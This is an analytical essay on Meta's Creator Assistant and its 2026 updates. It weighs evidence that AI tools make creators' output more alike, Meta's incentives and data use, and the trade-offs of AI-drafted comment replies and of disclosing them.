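In late 2023, the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* uses this gap to estimate the tool's effect. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, which is strong evidence that one tool can change a whole platform. The AI apparently wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it.

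The size of the effect is less certain, because the median petition also became 49% longer, and a change in length can look like a change in content when measured with embeddings. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, corrected his earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. When he reanalyzed about 6 million comments and compared only those of similar length, the effect disappeared.

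The same problem affected data from two technical sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT's release, but their average length also grew, from 103 words to 109 on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports no such convergence on the technical sites after accounting for length. Some of the 23% rise on Change.org may therefore have come from longer petitions. The story experiments are less vulnerable because they limited stories to eight sentences (Doshi and Hauser) or to between 250 and 350 words (Jo and Raghavan).

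AI can also increase the number of new ideas on a platform while making the average post less original. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a study that found this on an art-sharing site, where artists who used AI made more pictures. For example, if their output rose from 100 pictures with 10 novel ones to 150 pictures with 12 novel ones, the site would gain two novel pictures, but the novel share would fall from 10% to 8%.

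The people who contribute the new ideas may change too. According to *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a small group supplied most of them after the image generator Midjourney appeared, and free, open tools later brought in a wider group whose membership changed more. The extra ideas matter to Reels viewers only if the recommendation system finds them among the many ordinary posts.

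Zhang and colleagues ran the closest published test of a tool like Creator Assistant on their simulated platform. They had GPT-4 write three-day posting plans for artificial creators, based on current trends and each creator's recent results. The other creators followed a fixed template. Watch time barely changed, and views became only slightly less concentrated among the top creators. Income from viewers' gifts rose 3.6%, less than the normal variation between runs. These results suggest that ranking influences who gets watched more than planning does, but they don't show whether the simulated videos became more alike.

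### Where Meta's interests and a creator's differ

Meta ranks creators' posts, sells advertising around them and now advises creators on what to post. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $59.4 billion, nearly 98% of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue. Susan Li told investors that revenue depends on how engaging Meta's apps are and how well the company makes money from that engagement.

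This often suits creators. If the assistant helps a baker make a reel that keeps people on Facebook longer, Meta can show more ads and the baker earns money from more views.

Meta's and a creator's interests can differ on how much she should post. Suppose 100 bakers all double their output and people watch 10% more baking videos as a result. Meta can sell ads against 10% more viewing. If payment per view stays the same, each baker earns 10% more on average for twice the work, and her earnings per reel fall by 45%. Any one baker may still gain by posting more, because she takes viewers from the others.

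Meta also has a growing need for new posts. More than half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed is now less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. Other platforms have openly tried to increase posting. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes how LinkedIn estimated which members would post more if they got more reactions, then adjusted its ranking to get them those reactions. LinkedIn reported that this benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without making the site worse for readers. Nothing Meta has published shows that Creator Assistant favors frequent posting, but a creator who gets a suggestion to post daily may want to consider whether it would raise her income enough to justify the work.

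The assistant could also make creators more dependent on Facebook. It learns a creator's goals and preferences over time, and in its launch posts Meta doesn't mention a way to move that knowledge to another service. Work shaped around Facebook's trends may also suit YouTube less well.

Meanwhile, Meta is developing a source of videos that would compete with creators for viewers' time. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July that the company's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators post.

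Meta has its own reason to keep creators' work from becoming too alike. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the example of a platform with one creator who appeals to most people and another whose work is especially valuable to a small group. If the platform shows only the popular creator, the other one leaves, and the small group loses the videos it liked best. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure can prevent this, but it means showing some people videos they like less.

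*Performative Recommendation* (2023) proposes that platforms rank posts to reward creators for making something different. An adviser could also encourage variety by suggesting subjects that many viewers want and few creators cover. Meta hasn't said its assistant does this.

### Language models in the recommendation system

Meta now uses language models to choose which posts to show as well as to advise creators. In July 2026, Li said that a language model processes every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram and analyzes features such as topic and tone. Meta can use the results to rank and recommend posts and to enforce its content rules. It is working to extend the system to more of Facebook.

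Li did not connect this system to Creator Assistant. The system has completed coverage only of Instagram, while the assistant advises creators about Facebook. Meta hasn't said that the assistant uses any of these analyses.

The system could still affect how much creators benefit from following trends. A ranking model that relies mainly on past engagement has little data on a new reel. One that can identify the reel's subject could show a video about an obscure Finnish bread to people who like baking before anyone has shared the video. According to Li, Meta's largest ranking models can already identify high-quality new reels when creators post them. This could make unusual work less risky. But the same models could also recommend more of a familiar kind of video because it has done well before. Meta hasn't published figures on whether its recommendations have become more or less varied as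 a result.

### What Meta may do with the chats

Meta's policies appear to allow it to use a creator's conversations with the assistant to choose ads for her. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalize content and ads in most regions. The wording 9to5Mac quotes refers to "Meta AI, and our other AI features", so the policy is not limited to Meta's general chatbot.

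Facebook's privacy policy uses the name "AI at Meta" for all the generative AI features in the company's products. Naidu (2025) explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the information Facebook collects includes people's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions people request and their feedback. Creator Assistant fits the policy's description of AI at Meta, and Meta doesn't say in its posts about the assistant whether it is an exception.

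A baker who asks how to film in a small kitchen might therefore see ads for lights. If she asks about soda bread, Facebook might also show her more soda bread reels. The chat could then indirectly steer her toward what other bakers are doing, even if she ignored the assistant's answer.

Meta says it leaves sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views out of its ad targeting, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. A sponsor's offer or a plan for a new series isn't in any of those categories. People can limit which ads they see by adjusting their ad preferences, but this doesn't necessarily limit what Meta collects.

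It is less clear whether Meta may train its models on the chats. In a notice about businesses that use its AI to answer customers, Meta says it may use people's messages and feedback to improve AI at Meta. The notice doesn't cover creators' questions about their own posts, though a similar rule for Creator Assistant would be unsurprising. In a general statement about its training data, Meta says the data may include combined or de-identified information about consumers, which doesn't settle the question either. A creator who has promised to keep a sponsor's offer confidential would be safer leaving it out of the chat.

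## From advice to drafting, June to November 2026

At launch, Meta's Creator Assistant could suggest a reel, but the creator still had to plan it, film it and answer the comments. By November 2026, the assistant could also plan the shots, review a draft and write replies to viewers. Some of these abilities first appeared in a separate app.

### The new Creator Studio

On June 24, less than three weeks after the assistant's launch, Meta announced a phone app for Facebook creators with the assistant built in. The app is called Creator Studio, the name of a tool Meta closed in 2023. Creators can open the assistant from anywhere in the app, which prominently displays their latest post's performance, their progress toward their goals and the comments that need a reply.

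Meta promised that the app would know a creator's "voice, audience, and goals from the minute you first open it". Past posts could supply the voice and audience, but goals are harder to infer. Meta had said earlier in June that the assistant learns a creator's goals through use, so the app would have to ask creators who had never used the assistant for their goals, or guess them.

Unlike the old Creator Studio, the new app can't schedule posts or manage Pages, according to Net Influencer's *Facebook Creator Studio Opens to Creators After Beta Test*. Creators can schedule posts in the web version of the dashboard, where Meta had recently added a content calendar and bulk video uploads. Meta was also moving creator tools there from Meta Business Suite.

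In the same post, Meta announced that it was splitting the Professional Dashboard into a Business Dashboard for shops and other businesses and a Creator Dashboard for creators. The Creator Dashboard keeps the full set of tools and the most detailed figures. The baker might use the app to decide what to film, and the dashboard to schedule the reel and study its retention graph.

Meta tested the app with a small group of creators and opened it on August 12 to iPhone users in the United States and Canada. It said Reels, Feed posts and messages had distracted every creator when they tried to work inside the Facebook app. The admission is odd because Meta works hard to make Reels absorbing, but a separate app is a reasonable remedy.

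### The testers' gains

Meta released comments from four of the testers. Two reported gains in followers or earnings, though both results are less impressive than they first appear.

Mymanabites, who makes videos about food and wellness, used a feature called "Creators to Learn From", which showed her a video that had done well in her niche. She tried the same format, and her version brought her 4,000 new followers. But Net Influencer also reports that she had grown from 400 followers to more than 1.1 million in two years, an average of about 1,500 a day, so the video brought her less than three days' worth of average growth. Her growth may have slowed by 2026, in which case 4,000 would stand out more. She also said 82% of the video's audience didn't follow her, which is common for a reel.

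Michael Tushouse, who makes family and science videos, said the assistant found that his videos about homemade games were doing well. He made more of them, and his earnings rose 144% in the first seven days. A rise that large in one week could be luck. If two-thirds of a creator's weeks bring in between half and twice the usual amount, and the logarithm of weekly earnings follows a bell curve, about one week in ten would be at least 144% above the usual level by luck alone. Among 20 testers, about two would have such a week just after they started using the app, and a company looking for success stories would probably pick them.

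The assistant's advice may still have helped Tushouse. Making more of what already works is sensible, and he may have overlooked the pattern himself. A figure for his next three months or the average change among all the testers would be more informative, but Meta published neither with these stories.

Mymanabites' example also shows how the app could make creators' work more alike. Meta says the app's tips can show "what has led to success for other creators who have a similar audience". If the app shows the same successful video to 500 food creators, many of them may copy its format.

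### The assistant in Edits

Meta has a separate assistant for Edits, its video-editing app, which competes with CapCut. The Next Web's *Meta adds an AI assistant and desktop version to its CapCut rival* reported that Meta was already testing this assistant with attendees of a company event in June, a week after launching Creator Assistant. On September 30, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Meta adds AI assistant to Edits* that Edits users would get it "soon".

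The Edits assistant resembles Creator Assistant but works with Instagram data. It uses the account's follows, views, video retention, likes and shares, along with comments, Instagram trends and the audience's interests. Creators tap a chat icon while editing to ask the assistant a question, and it can suggest topics and point out trending audio.

A baker who publishes on both Instagram and Facebook could get different advice from the two assistants. Both sets of advice could be right if her Instagram followers like quick recipes and her Facebook viewers prefer long explanations. Meta doesn't describe a way for the assistants to share information about her, so she may have to explain her goals to each one.

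The Next Web suggested that Meta wants to stop creators from turning to ChatGPT for ideas and analysis. Editing is a good time for Meta to offer its own advice, because the creator can still act on it. If the assistant tells her that viewers usually leave during her introductions, she can cut the introduction right away.

Hutchinson was unimpressed, arguing that a creator's own ideas presumably built her audience and that handing the thinking to an AI tool could dilute her originality. Still, he saw some logic in using it for inspiration. His objection applies more to creators who accept whatever the assistant proposes than to those who use it to find where viewers lose interest.

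### The November update

In early November, Meta added four functions to Creator Assistant. They partly fulfill Meta's promise at launch that later features would help creators act on what they learned.

The assistant can now alert creators to trends in their niche without being asked, which could spread a trend much faster. In the earlier example of a trending song, the assistant's suggestion reached only 10% of food creators because most didn't ask for ideas. If an alert reached 50% and the same share of recipients used the song, its use would rise by 10 percentage points instead of 2.

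Alerts are most useful early in a trend, when few creators have joined it. The baker needs at least an afternoon to film a reel, and a sourdough reel takes two days. By the time she posts, many others who got the same alert may have posted too. Alerts also give her another reason to open Facebook, which benefits Meta even when the trend is a poor fit for her.

The second function turns an idea into a storyboard, which lays out the video scene by scene, and a shot list, which sets out what to film. If the baker types "soda bread in an afternoon", the assistant might propose opening with a close-up of the cracked crust, going back to the flour and buttermilk, and ending with butter melting on a slice. Her shot list would put the crust last, although it comes first in the reel. That could save a beginner from discovering during editing that she ate the bread without filming the opening shot.

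By producing a storyboard, the assistant also does some of the work of carrying out an idea. This kind of division of labor reduced variety in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The baker's kitchen, hands and voice will still differ from everyone else's.

Creators can also upload a draft before posting and get "specific feedback on what's working or could be better", according to a Meta passage quoted by Hutchinson. The assistant can probably now process at least part of a video, such as the speech or some of the frames. At launch, Meta had mentioned only figures from attached posts. Meta doesn't specify in the quoted passage what the assistant examines, so creators can't assume that it detects a blurry shot or a badly chosen song.

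This function is more useful than an explanation after the fact because a draft is easy to fix. But nobody has watched the draft yet, so it has no retention graph. When the assistant flags an introduction as too long, it is predicting from other videos.

The fourth function finds the most relevant questions in the comments and writes replies in the creator's voice. The new Creator Studio app already had a similar tool. Adding this function to the assistant may have made it available to creators without the app, such as those in India.

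### Who sends the replies

The assistant probably doesn't post replies without the creator's approval, though Hutchinson's name for the new function, "automated comment replies", may suggest that it does. In June, Meta said creators could "edit and approve" the replies drafted in Creator Studio before posting them. In August, it said the creator would "always have the final say before anything goes live".

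Most likely, the assistant writes the reply and the creator sends it. "Automated" is Hutchinson's word and doesn't appear in what he quotes from Meta. In August, he called replies "Creator Studio automation" in the same article in which he quoted Meta's promise that creators would have the final say, so he seems to mean that the replies are written automatically. Meta's November statement that "you decide what happens next" supports this reading, though it concerns storyboards and drafts of posts.

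How much the baker's approval means depends on how carefully she reads. Suppose she gets 200 comments that deserve an answer. Writing the replies herself, at 30 seconds each, would take 100 minutes. Spending 10 seconds reading each comment and its draft would take about 33 minutes. If she approved a draft every two seconds, she would finish in under seven minutes but would hardly have read them.

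Mistakes can matter even in a comment section. If a viewer asks whether the rye loaf is safe for someone with a nut allergy, the assistant might answer from the recipe in the caption, but the baker may know she made almond cake on the same counter that morning. A wrong reply would appear under her name, so the viewer would have good reason to trust it.

Meta's marketing promises creators both control and speed, but a creator who checks every draft gives up some of the speed. The app's description, which 9to5Mac quotes, offers a way to "instantly reply to fans and still sound like yourself".

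Viewers probably see only the creator's name beside a reply, with no label saying that AI wrote it. Meta labels dubbed reels, but its June announcement mentions no label for replies, and neither does the coverage of the August and November releases. A label would also weaken the main selling point, that the reply sounds like the creator.

### What creators and critics think of the replies

The creators whose opinions Meta published liked the reply tool. Mad Maxy, who runs a motorcycle brand with more than five million followers, said he had "never been big on responding to comments before". He called the tool a "HUGE, huge time-saver" and said it had brought a new level of engagement to his account. Becky Bee, who makes videos about marriage and parenting, began answering more comments on her reels and said engagement then rose on her text posts too.

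These reactions are believable, but they don't show that AI writes good replies. Mad Maxy compared the tool with answering few comments or none. Becky Bee credited her gain to answering more people, and she might have gained as much by typing the answers herself. The tool's benefit may be that it gets busy creators to answer at all. That is a real benefit for someone with five million followers, who can't write back to everyone alone.

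Hutchinson found some uses of the app "potentially disingenuous" and warned that simulating engagement, instead of offering real interaction, could hurt a creator's performance. He still thought the app might be worth exploring because it saves effort. Meta had said the replies would raise engagement "without sacrificing authenticity". Whether they do depends partly on what authenticity means to fans, since some may care only that the answer is correct and friendly, while others want to know that the creator read what they wrote.

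### Experiments on AI-written messages

Research on private messages supports both sides. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text. Either both people in a pair, only one, or neither could use short replies suggested by AI. People who had the suggestions used them for 14.3% of their messages. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive in tone, and people rated partners who used more of them as more cooperative.

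But people who suspected their partner of using the suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative. The researchers didn't assign suspicion at random, so some participants may have disliked a partner first and suspected AI use afterward. Even so, the two results together suggest AI replies can improve a conversation as long as nobody notices them.

A second experiment, with 299 pairs, varied the tone of the suggestions. Pairs who got positive suggestions had more positive conversations than pairs who got negative ones or none. The tone Meta chooses for its drafts could therefore affect how creators sound, even if they edit the drafts. For example, a sarcastic reviewer might gradually start to sound more cheerful than his fans expect.

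Other experiments separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people think wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a response from either a chatbot or another person. The researchers varied the label independently, so some people read a chatbot's response that they believed a human had written. People felt more heard by the chatbot's responses than by the human ones, but less heard when a response was labeled as AI.

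Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the responses, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the responses more empathic and supportive. Those of them who suspected that the human had used AI for help rated the responses lower than those who didn't. A fan who wonders whether the baker really wrote her reply is in a similar situation.

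The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care. Those should matter less when a viewer asks about oven temperature, and Meta's November tool is meant to pick out questions. An AI reply is riskier when a viewer writes that the rye loaf reminds him of his late grandmother.

All these experiments involved private conversations between two people, often about something personal. Fans who comment on a reel may expect less, because many know that a creator with five million followers can't answer everyone, and some may already assume an employee writes the replies.

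### Whether to tell viewers

Most viewers probably can't tell from one reply whether AI wrote it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to judge whether a human or an AI had written personal profiles. Participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Language models have improved since then, but a comment section gives viewers more to go on than one profile does. Someone who scrolls past 50 replies from the baker may notice that they all thank the viewer, repeat the question and end with the same emoji.

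If she tells viewers that she used AI, she will probably lose some of their trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people, such as professors, managers and designers, who had used AI in their work. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed this than in those who said nothing. But people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

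A creator who thinks only of her reputation therefore has to choose between losing a little trust for certain by disclosing and possibly losing more by being exposed. If exposure would lose her twice as much trust as disclosure, keeping quiet is better for her only while the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance grows with every reply she sends, and one screenshot of two fans getting the same "personal" answer could expose her. Fans also have an interest in knowing, however likely she is to be exposed.

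She could avoid much of the problem by having the assistant draft answers only to factual questions. She would check those answers and could say on her Page that she uses AI for them. She could then use the time saved to write to the man with the grandmother herself.
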